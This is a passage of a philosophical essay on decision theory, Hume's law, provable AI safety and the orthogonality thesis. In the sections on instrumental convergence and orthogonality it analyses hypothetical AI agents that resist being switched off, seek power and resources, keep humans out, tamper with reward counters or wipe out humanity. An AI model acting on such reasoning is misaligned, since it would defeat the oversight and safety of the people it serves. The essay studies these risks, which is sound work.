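It seems reasonable to let Maurice make this distinction, since courage is something a person might care about. But if a moderate Humean lets everyone make any distinction they like, nobody's preferences will be circular, and moderate Humeanism becomes the same as extreme Humeanism. To prevent this, she must say which differences between outcomes can justify a preference. She might allow cowardice but not the day of the week. She could then criticize Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, but she would be making a judgement about what is worth caring about, which a Humean isn't supposed to do.

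*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) argues that Broome's argument doesn't undermine moderate Humeanism. According to the paper, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a decision problem captures everything relevant, so nobody may add distinctions afterwards to rescue a bad set of preferences. This helps with Maurice, who can explain what he cares about before he chooses, but it helps much less when people can only observe an agent's behaviour and have to guess which differences matter to it. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, also criticizes attempts to save the axioms from counterexamples by redescribing outcomes.

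Another drawback of very fine descriptions is that nobody can use them. Kim argues that no human being could have preferences among outcomes described in enough detail to answer every question about what might happen, so it makes no sense to demand that such preferences be coherent. He thinks people should be coherent within a particular decision, and he describes evidence that they often make up their preferences as they go along. In one experiment, most students chose a job paying $36,500 with 5 days' holiday over one paying $31,500 with 15 days. But when the experimenters asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday as good as the one with 15, most of them named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with 15 days.

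Bales concludes that people can't use the axioms to predict what an AI system will do if they know only that it maximizes expected utility. They also need to know something about its utility function.

### A limit on combinations of ends

A theory that concerns only means and ends can still rule out some ends. According to *Rational choice*, an agent is rational if no series of decisions could lead her to an outcome she wouldn't have chosen from all those available at the start.

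Suppose a woman is going to a party. If she could choose freely between no wine, one glass and two glasses, she would choose one. But in a choice between only two of these amounts, she takes the larger. The host offers her a glass and will offer a second if she accepts. Because she would take the second too, she will end up with either none or two, rather than the one she wanted. If she foresees this, she will want the host to limit her to one glass.

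She can't always solve the problem by choosing her means more carefully. Suppose she has to pick one of two bars. The first serves either no wine or two glasses, and the second serves either one glass or two. She will drink two glasses whichever bar she picks. So the fault is in the combination of her ends, and anyone can point it out without criticizing her taste for wine.

This constrains ends, but only weakly. Someone can satisfy it while preferring apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, as long as she is content with whatever her choices lead to. Parfit's man satisfies it too if his indifference to future Tuesdays doesn't frustrate his other choices. The destroyer easily satisfies it, since he has a single ranking of outcomes and always picks the highest-ranked one available.

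### How harmless aims can lead to harmful means

An agent can do harm without aiming to destroy anything. Imagine an AI system built to count the blades of grass in a garden. It can't finish the count if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would count faster with more cameras and computers, so it has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to keep out the gardener, who wants to mow the lawn. A system with a very different aim, such as making paperclips, would have reasons to do many of the same things.

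Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Tarsney quotes Nick Bostrom's 2012 definition, which says that achieving a convergent instrumental goal would help an agent achieve its final goal across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The usual candidates are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, information, greater intelligence and resources. Most of these are forms of power, meaning the ability to affect what happens. If the idea is right, the benefactor and the destroyer might both begin by trying to gain control of the same laboratory.

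According to Tarsney, J. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that some goals are convergent but doubted that power is one of them. Gallow pointed out that it is easy to make the claim that power is a convergent goal true by definition. If "power" means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then every agent has a reason to want it, but this is uninteresting. In real life, getting power means giving up other things. David Thorstad criticized a set of mathematical results that supposedly show that AI agents will seek power, arguing that they don't.

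Tarsney tried to find out how much of the claim is true without assuming anything about an agent's particular goals. He assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other and rules out only complete indifference. He measured power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about.

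His simplest result concerns an agent choosing between two positions, where the first offers every option the second does and more. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first, because it loses no options by doing so and for some goals the extra ones are better. If the first position expands the agent's options in every direction, as a large supply of money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

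Survival fits this pattern well. A surviving agent can usually get much the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it has other options. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it.

An agent may also take risks for power. Suppose its expected utility is 0.6 in its present position and would be 0.9 in a stronger one, but that an attempt to get there fails with probability p and leaves it with 0. It should make the attempt if

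(1 − p) × 0.9 > 0.6,

which means if p is less than one third.

These results need one position to offer everything that the other does. Most real choices open some doors and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which position is more powerful. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. His argument is easy to follow with four outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and one a utility of 0. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome 1 and the rest 0. Their best expected utilities are:

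| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the one thing it dislikes, and the second wants help getting the one thing it likes. Nobody can predict which position an unknown agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

Instrumental convergence makes a much stronger prediction when an agent could gain almost absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent in Tarsney's framework would find that attractive, unless it already expects to do very well or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. Instrumental convergence predicts little in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for such control and seeking power means giving up a quiet life.

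Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so accommodating that any of them could get whatever toppings they suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't give way, as with the grass counter and the gardener.

Gallow's doubts and Tarsney's results are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear. More power is useful for most aims if getting it has no drawbacks, but that doesn't establish that an actual AI system would accept the drawbacks to get it. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that real systems will have anything like random goals. Training might make them averse to power, or give them aims that people would be happy for them to achieve.

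### What would settle the matter

Reversing the benefactor's preferences proves that the axioms do not favour good aims, so no experiment could show that they do. Whether AI systems will seek dangerous amounts of power is a different kind of question, and evidence could make a large difference to how we answer it.

Researchers would need to know what sorts of goals their training methods produce, including how often systems come out hard to please or averse to power. They would need to know how closely the systems approximate expected utility maximizers, since Tarsney's results depend on the assumption that they do, and he is sceptical of the argument that avoiding losses would make them so. They would also need realistic estimates of how likely an attempt to gain power is to succeed and what the system would lose if it failed. Tarsney thinks it would be most interesting to calculate how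 likely an agent is to seek power when its chances are poor and it would lose a lot by failing.

Researchers could investigate part of this experimentally by giving systems a variety of harmless tasks, offering them more access or resources than they need, and varying the risk and how much they must give up in exchange. If systems with very different tasks kept accepting even when they had to give up a lot, that would support the worry about instrumental convergence. If they accepted only when they had to give up little and the extra resources were plainly useful for the task, that would count against the worry, though only for situations like those in the experiment. Tarsney's prediction is strongest for an offer of near-absolute power, which researchers can't safely make for real.

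## What logic and proof can guarantee

The axioms of rational choice favour no aim, but they are only a small part of logic. Some other argument might start from facts about people and the world and reach a conclusion about what to pursue. In his *Treatise*, Hume gave the best-known reason for doubting this. He noticed that writers on morality begin with statements about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not" in every sentence. He wanted them to explain how this new relation could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it".

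For example, someone might argue that the madman ought not to start a nuclear war because it would kill millions of people. Hardly anyone would reject the conclusion, but it doesn't follow from that fact alone. The argument also needs a premise such as "nobody ought to kill millions of people", which already contains an "ought".

### From "is" to "ought"

Hume's law is the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior produced an apparent counterexample.

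1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid, because any statement p entails "p or q", whatever q is. If the conclusion is normative, Prior has derived an "ought" from an "is". If it isn't, he can use it as a descriptive premise in another valid argument:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
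3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Here the conclusion is plainly normative, so Hume's law seems to fail either way.

Someone who believes Prior's "either ... or" statement only because tea is popular can't use it to conclude that New Zealanders ought to be shot. She would first have to learn that tea isn't popular, and she would then lose her grounds for the statement. But this doesn't explain where Prior's argument goes wrong.

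Charles Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a 2023 book by the philosopher Gillian Russell, describes a repair to Hume's law that he proposed in 1989. The first argument stays valid if "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is replaced with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", so the "ought" there is vacuous. In the second argument, replacing those words in the premise alone would make the argument invalid. Under Pigden's version of the law, an "ought" can appear in the conclusion of a valid argument with no "ought" in its premises only if it is vacuous. On his account the same restriction applies to "hedgehogs", because logic never adds new subject matter.

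Pigden's repair has trouble with the principle that "ought" implies "can". If a lifeguard can't save both of two drowning swimmers, it seems to follow that it isn't true that she ought to save both. The "ought" isn't vacuous, because the inference fails if we replace "ought to" with "wants to". Pigden has to deny that the inference is valid by logic alone, although many logicians study systems in which "ought" is a logical word like "not" or "all".

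Russell (2022), in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, found a proof that works in such systems. They represent the ways things could be as a set of possible worlds and mark some of the worlds as ideal. Something ought to be the case if it is true in every ideal world. Marking different worlds as ideal changes the norms and leaves the facts alone, so Russell counts a sentence as normative if such a change could turn it from true to false. Her proof then takes four steps:

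1. Take any case in which some descriptive premises are true.
2. Change which worlds are ideal so that the normative conclusion is false.
3. The premises are still true, because they don't depend on which worlds are ideal.
4. So the premises can be true and the conclusion false, which means that the argument is invalid.

Russell's theorem makes an exception for arguments whose premises, if true, make the conclusion true whichever worlds are ideal, because step 2 is impossible for them. Prior's first argument is one of these, since if tea is popular in England, his "either ... or" statement is true whatever anyone ought to do to New Zealanders. The lifeguard argument is another, since if there is no possible world where she saves both swimmers, there is no ideal world where she does. Prior's second argument doesn't need the exception, because its premises taken together aren't descriptive.

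The exceptions can therefore rule out an obligation to do the impossible, but they can't help someone choose between possible aims, because their conclusions would be true whatever the norms were.

Pigden argues that Hume's law doesn't show that there are no facts about what is worth pursuing. Russell proves, in the same way as Hume's law, that premises about the past don't entail conclusions about the future, and that premises about particular things don't entail conclusions about everything. Nobody concludes from this that statements about tomorrow can't be true. Parfit could therefore accept Hume's law and still hold that everyone has a reason to avoid agony.

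Some philosophers object that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way, so a complete non-moral description of an act would settle whether it was wrong. Pigden replies that the description may necessarily settle this without doing so as a matter of logic. Someone who denied that the pain torture causes makes it wrong would be making a terrible mistake, but not a logical one.

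An argument for an aim therefore needs at least one premise about what matters, as Gewirth's argument did when Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised it.

### Accepting a premise and acting on it

Even if an agent accepts all the right premises, it may not draw the conclusion. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, made this point in a short dialogue in 1895. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two statements from geometry:

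- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise doesn't yet accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other, and challenges Achilles to force him to. Achilles asks him to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise gladly accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise accepts that too. Achilles protests that "Logic would take you by the throat, and force you to do it!" The Tortoise asks him to write this down as well. When the narrator returns, Achilles's notebook is nearly full.

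The Tortoise lacks a disposition to infer, and accepting more statements cannot replace it. The same problem arises with aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives John Broome's example of a man in a burning hotel. He intends to live and knows that he can escape only through the open window, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. Suppose a friend persuades him to adopt the further aim of taking the means to his aims. If he is like the Tortoise, he will not take the means to that aim either.

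James Dreier concluded from such cases that instrumental rationality has a special status. Nobody can give reasons to a person who never moves from ends to means, so Dreier thought that all reasons must ultimately be instrumental. The reply in the encyclopedia is that this disposition may be necessary for having any reasons at all without determining what those reasons are.

Korsgaard used the same puzzle against realists such as Parfit. If it is just a fact that people ought to take the means to their ends, someone can ask why he ought to apply that fact to what he does, and he can ask the same about any further fact of that kind. A realist can answer that nobody needs a further reason to do what he ought to do, but that answer wouldn't get the person asking to act.

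People can also draw the conclusion and then ignore it. In Schueler's *Why "oughts" are not facts* (1995), the narrator agrees with old Mrs. Ganderhoot that he ought to help her across a busy road, then runs across without her. Similarly, a language model may state a safety rule correctly, even explain why it is a good rule, and still break it. Adding an instruction to follow all instructions would help only if the model already tended to follow them.

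A safety proof shows that, in a model of the world, a system meets a specification. The proof reasons about the system from outside, so nobody has to persuade the system of anything. In the same way, engineers who build a thermostat to switch off the heating at a certain temperature can work out what it will do.

### A controller that never exceeds 80 degrees

Imagine a factory that heats a liquid in a tank. The specification is that the temperature must never exceed 80 degrees. The engineers' model of the tank consists of these assumptions:

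- The liquid starts at 20 degrees.
- A thermometer gives the exact temperature once a second.
- With the heater on, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees in a second.
- With the heater off, it doesn't rise.

The controller follows one rule. It turns the heater on for the next second if the thermometer reads 78 or less, and otherwise turns the heater off.

Write T for the temperature at one reading and T′ for the temperature at any moment up to the next reading. Suppose that T is no more than 80. There are two cases:

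if T ≤ 78, then T′ ≤ T + 2 ≤ 80;

if 78 < T ≤ 80, then T′ ≤ T ≤ 80.

So if the temperature is within the limit at one reading, it stays within the limit until the next. It is within the limit at the start, so it always will be. Engineers call a condition that stays true at every step an invariant.

The proof covers every possible sequence of temperatures for as long as the factory runs. Testing can't establish this much, because a test covers only the temperatures that occur during it.

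Now suppose the tank is sealed and the warm liquid slowly gives off gas. One night, with the thermometer at 74, the pressure bursts the tank and injures two workers. The proof contains no mistake, and the temperature never exceeded 80 degrees.

The specification failed here. The engineers wanted nobody to get hurt, but they wrote down only a limit on temperature. They could have added a limit on pressure, which would have required adding gas to the model, but someone would have had to think of it, because checking the proof would not have revealed the omission.

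The model can also be wrong about things it includes. If a chemical reaction in the liquid produces heat, the temperature may keep rising after the controller turns the heater off. It could reach 85 degrees even though the specification had the right limit and the controller did what the engineers proved it would.

The running system may also differ from the one they verified. Suppose a technician who wants the tank to heat up faster changes 78 to 79 in the controller's software. The temperature can now reach 79 + 2 = 81 degrees, and the proof is about a controller that the factory no longer uses. A faulty chip or a loose wire could have the same effect.

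These failures happen in practice. In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once) that other researchers had formally verified. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions about the unverified software around the verified parts, mistakes in specifications, and faults in the verification tools. Fonseca's team found no errors in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered, which is good evidence that verification works where it applies.

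### Proposals for provably safe AI

In their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed using proofs of this kind to control artificial general intelligence. They argued that people should build such systems to provably meet human requirements, and that no other approach could guarantee control. They expected AI to do most of the difficult work. Finding a proof may take enormous ingenuity, but a short, simple program can check each step of a finished one. People could therefore rely on a proof from an AI system they didn't trust, much as they can check a completed sudoku without trusting whoever solved it.

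David Dalrymple and a large group of colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). On their definition, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave,
- a safety specification, which states a property the system should have,
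- a verifier, which provides assurance that the system has that property according to the world model.

The framework doesn't require a complete model of the world. The model has to include every effect relevant to the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where feasible. The tank's model is cautious if the heater adds only about 1 degree a second, because the engineers allowed for 2. But the specification covers only temperature, so the model can meet these requirements without including pressure. The framework makes explicit that the guarantee depends on a specification, but people still have to find out what belongs in that specification.

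Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objected mainly to the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology don't provide anything like a complete set of rules for working out what will happen in a hospital or a city. Even if they did, he argued, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Proving that a system giving medical advice will never cause a death would require a model of human bodies and of what patients do with the advice.

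This objection is strong against guarantees about everything an AI system might cause, but much weaker against narrower ones, such as a proof that a computer will run only software with a valid digital signature. Tegmark and Omohundro were also interested in these narrower guarantees, which could prevent some disasters even if nobody can define a disaster precisely.

Proof writing has advanced faster than any other part of the plan. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, again including Tegmark, gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and on 27% in Lean, a proof assistant in which people usually have to spell out more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best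 result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. But the researchers supplied the specifications, so these results don't measure whether a model can identify what is missing from one.

Work on world models is less advanced. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes a research direction rather than a finished system. It proposes that agents should learn models of their surroundings that people or programs can also analyse formally. According to the paper, earlier research has shown that an agent can learn such a model with a measurable error. Suppose the factory had a learned model that always predicted each second's temperature to within 1 degree. The engineers could then lower the switching point from 78 to 77, provided that the model also predicted cooling of at least 1 degree a second with the heater off.

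A model's measured error is also a reliable guide only in conditions like those where it was measured. A model could predict the tank's behavior correctly for months and be badly wrong in the minute before an explosion, because it had no data from one. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that cites 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe. Mistakes can also arise in what the system observes or remembers and in how it evaluates and carries out its plans, and they can persist when the system updates itself.

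As of late 2026, AI systems can write many of the proofs that the proposals of 2023 and 2024 called for, but none of this work guarantees that a general-purpose AI system will be safe in the real world.

### What no program can check

Some researchers think it is mathematically impossible to guarantee safe outcomes. Their argument goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program, H. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

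The same is true of a program that checks for harm. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it would ever open the factory's drain and flood the street. Take any program Q that has no access to the drain, and write a new program:

run Q, and if Q stops, open the drain.

The new program floods the street if and only if Q stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any such program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

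Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any human. They assumed it would contain a program that could run anything a universal computer can run, on input that might be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating this program to find out whether it would do harm, which they argued is impossible in theory and in practice.

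The theorems are correct, but they rule out only a single method that works for every program. They don't show that any particular program is impossible to verify. Turing's and Rice's theorems don't affect the two-line proof about the tank. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary laptop also satisfies Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption. Engineers can still verify the particular programs they install on a laptop, even though nobody can predict what every possible program would do on one.

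Designers can also refuse to run anything they can't verify. They might use a checker that returns "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know". Turing's argument doesn't rule out a checker whose "safe" is always correct, as long as it sometimes returns "don't know". A factory could run only the programs marked "safe". It would reject some harmless ones, which might be expensive, but no program it ran would open the drain if the checker's model of the factory was accurate. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on a similar rule, which requires the builder of a system to supply a proof with it.

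Engineers can also verify the program's surroundings instead of the program itself. If the drain has no electrical connection to the computer, they don't need to know what the program would do if it could control the drain. The guarantee depends on their model of the surroundings, and a clever system might find a route they overlooked, such as asking someone on staff to open the drain by hand.

For the language models now in use, undecidability is less of an obstacle than size. A model that reads and writes a limited amount of text always stops, so in principle someone could check its output for every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, there are

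50,000^1,000

possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, a number with about 4,700 digits. To avoid checking them one by one, researchers would need to find some structure in the model that a proof could use, as the engineers used the fact that the tank heats slowly. They would also need a precise definition of a harmful answer, and nobody has one.

### Arguments from evidence

Where proof isn't available, engineers often use a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies became interested in them.

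A safety case for the tank might include the proof about temperature, but it would also have to deal with pressure. The engineers might fit a relief valve, test it 500 times and find that it opened every time. This doesn't prove that it will open next time. But if its chance of failing were as high as 0.6% in each test, it would have passed all 500 only about one time in twenty, because

0.994^500 ≈ 0.05.

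So the tests are good evidence that the chance of failure is lower than that. The rest of the safety case might cover what inspectors found, how staff would respond to an alarm, and what went wrong at similar factories.

New information can undermine a safety case, but not a valid proof. A conclusion that follows logically from some premises still follows when someone adds another. But suppose the engineers learn that they tested the valve with clean water, while the tank holds a syrup that clogs it. All 500 results are still true, but they are now much weaker evidence that the valve will work.

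A safety case can deal with dangers that nobody knows how to model, but its quality depends on how hard people look for them. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A proof checker rejects a proof with a missing step, but no program forces the writer of a safety case to look for evidence of danger.

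OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes applying the idea before an AI system is finished. It recommends requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for some results and not others. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model was misaligned. Training is a sensible place to start because a model that can use tools may do damage before its release.

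OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doesn't claim to have reached that standard. It admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The valve's 500 tests are informative because the valve in the factory is the same as the one in the tests. But a model that has had another month of training may behave differently from the one that passed last month's tests, and may also be better at recognising a test.

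The word "acceptably" in the definition also raises Hume's problem again. Two inspectors could agree on every test result and on the chance that the tank will burst this year, and still disagree about whether to switch it on. To conclude that the tank is acceptably safe, they need a premise about how much risk the factory may impose on its workers, and they can't get that premise from the tests.

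## Whether more intelligent agents have better aims

In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Under this orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. In his best-known example, a machine far cleverer than any human has only one final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. If he is right, the inspectors can't assume that a machine intelligent enough to work out how much risk is acceptable would also care enough about the workers to act on the answer.

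The claim that clever agents can have bad aims is about which agents are possible. People often confuse it with two stronger claims, that such agents would be easy to build and that they are likely to exist. A machine whose only aim is to count blades of grass might be easy to build, because a programmer can write down what counts as success, but it is unlikely to exist because hardly anyone would pay for it. A machine with the aims of a good nurse might be very hard to build and still be likely to exist, because so many people want one that they will keep trying.

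Bostrom also thought it would be easier to give a machine a simple goal like making paperclips than to give it human values. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis. Even if the thesis is true, intelligence and good aims could be correlated in practice, just as height and weight are correlated even though some tall people weigh very little.

### Which agents are possible

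In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the claim about possibility. He uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency at achieving goals in all sorts of situations, which is close to instrumental rationality. He admits that the thesis is literally false, because an agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent can't do much with a goal so complicated that it takes twenty years to check. He argues that, apart from such exceptions, highly intelligent agents could have more or less any goal.

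He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI chooses whatever actions it expects to earn the most reward, and its method is the same whatever the reward is for. No real computer could run it, because it would need unlimited computing power. But suppose someone asked such an agent to design a smaller one that could exist in the real world and would make as many paperclips as possible. Anyone who thinks an efficient paperclip maker is impossible has to say that even this designer would fail, that human society would fail even if it worked on the project for a million years, and that no course of training or evolution could produce such a paperclip maker.

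Armstrong also points out that people already use their intelligence for aims they don't share. A man threatened by a gunman might solve equations or walk dogs as well as he ever could. Armstrong suggests building the gunman and the victim into one machine, so that one part measures progress towards a goal and punishes the rest if there is too little.

A machine can raise a measurement without producing more of what it measures. For example, if it is rewarded whenever a counter records a new paperclip, it might get more reward by tampering with the counter than by making paperclips. This makes it harder to give a machine a specific goal, but it doesn't make good aims more likely, since a machine that aims only to raise a count is no kinder than one that aims only to make paperclips.

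Armstrong argues against the view that all superintelligent machines would end up with the same few goals, whatever their designers intended. He replies that designers who suspected this would try to prevent it. For example, a designer with immoral goals would do everything possible to build a machine that didn't care about morality. For the view to be true, all such efforts would have to fail.

He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A less intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips could use the oracle to find which of its options would produce the most paperclips, and then choose that one. Together, the two would act as a superintelligent paperclip maker. Anyone who denies that this is possible must claim that nobody could build such an oracle, or that it would stop working when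 a machine with the wrong goal consulted it.

These arguments make it hard to maintain that intelligence rules out bad aims, but they give little idea of how often intelligent agents will have them. Armstrong says the arguments matter to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept a version of Bostrom's thesis but deny that it shows AI to be a threat to human survival. They set out the usual argument for that conclusion roughly as follows:

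1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans couldn't control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity.

They think that line 1 is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, but at a higher level. Line 2 is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to whatever goal one has been given. They say each line is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but the conclusion doesn't follow because the two senses differ.

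Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of "intelligence" in both lines. If both are about general intelligence, line 2 is doubtful. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing and sometimes change them, so a machine that surpassed humans in almost every area should be able to do this too.

If both lines are about instrumental intelligence, line 1 is doubtful. Programs already play the board game Go better than any human, but they are no danger to anyone, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to reason about more than the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could realize this would never wonder whether some things matter more than winning at Go.

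Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), he agrees that a Go-playing machine could consider whether other things matter more than Go. But being able to consider an idea is different from believing it. A more intelligent machine is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. If "better" just means "leading to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same, and a more intelligent Go program would be less likely to believe that it is.

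Häggström also imagines a paperclip maker considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the standard it already has, the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually result in fewer paperclips, so it would keep its current goal.

The paperclip maker might change its goal under threat. Suppose a more powerful machine demands that it adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the powerful machine will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, the powerful machine will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker would then rewrite its own goal, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

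I think Häggström is right that such a machine is conceivable. Müller and Cannon compare general intelligence to the intelligence of an army general, who keeps rethinking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But she is still reasoning about means to an end, which is winning the war. They need a case where she asks whether the war is worth winning and stops fighting because it isn't.

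People sometimes give up an aim in this way. Häggström suggests this is because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. He may be right, but a machine that learned from people might be just as unsure of its goals. He starts from a machine with a single fixed goal and doesn't show that intelligent machines will have one.

### Whether a superintelligence would discover morality

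Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if certain views about morality were true. The argument runs as follows:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find out what they are.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. So a superintelligent agent would be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

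Häggström calls this combination of views a "tall order", but each has defenders. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so fewer probably hold both views.

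Line 4 is also weaker than it sounds. Someone can be motivated to keep a promise and still break it because they want something else more. Many internalists also hold only that moral judgements motivate agents who are practically rational or psychologically normal, and a machine might be neither.

Dung's main objection applies even to the strongest form of internalism. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give good advice, yet be completely unmoved by any of it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that when she calls something wrong, she isn't making a genuine moral judgement, because a genuine one would move her. Likewise, if a machine explained why killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung notes, "is not comforting".

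A realist could answer that a machine unable to make genuine moral judgements lacks an important ability, and so isn't superintelligent. But this only changes what we call the machine, which could still predict what people would do and outwit them.

Realists don't need to accept line 3. Parfit thought that some reasons don't depend on desire, but that beliefs about them don't always move people. On his view, an agent that ignores the agony it causes is failing to respond to a reason, and so is substantively irrational. Realism alone doesn't settle whether an agent that gets better at finding means will also get better at responding to such reasons.

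Even if the argument worked, humans might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. A machine that discovered this and acted on it might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best arrangement of matter for this, so we would all die. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would use nearly everything to maximize pleasure but leave the Milky Way to humans.

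### Whether moral learning comes with intelligence

The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more modest argument, which Dung also discusses. Railton thinks learning to notice what matters morally may depend on the same abilities as learning to notice what is relevant to a factual question, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a machine that learned to think well in general would probably learn to respond to moral considerations too, and its designers couldn't easily remove this ability without making it less intelligent.

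Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from caring about its conclusions. A machine that wanted only paperclips might write better ethics papers than anyone and have no motive to act on them. This is a good reply to someone who says that a superintelligence must be moral, but it is less effective against Railton, who claims only that intelligence and moral sensitivity usually develop together. Answering him requires evidence about how machines learn.

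Dung finds some evidence in reinforcement learning, where the designers choose what to reward. With suitable training, a system can become extremely good at earning rewards for something pointless. Video-game programs, for example, have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game properly. In this kind of training, what a system pursues seems largely independent of how well it pursues it.

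But these systems are narrow. Dung acknowledges that it is an open question whether a machine could learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks no matter what it was rewarded for. Language models, the most general systems so far, first learn to predict human-written text, which is full of human values.

### Values as a way of deciding what is relevant

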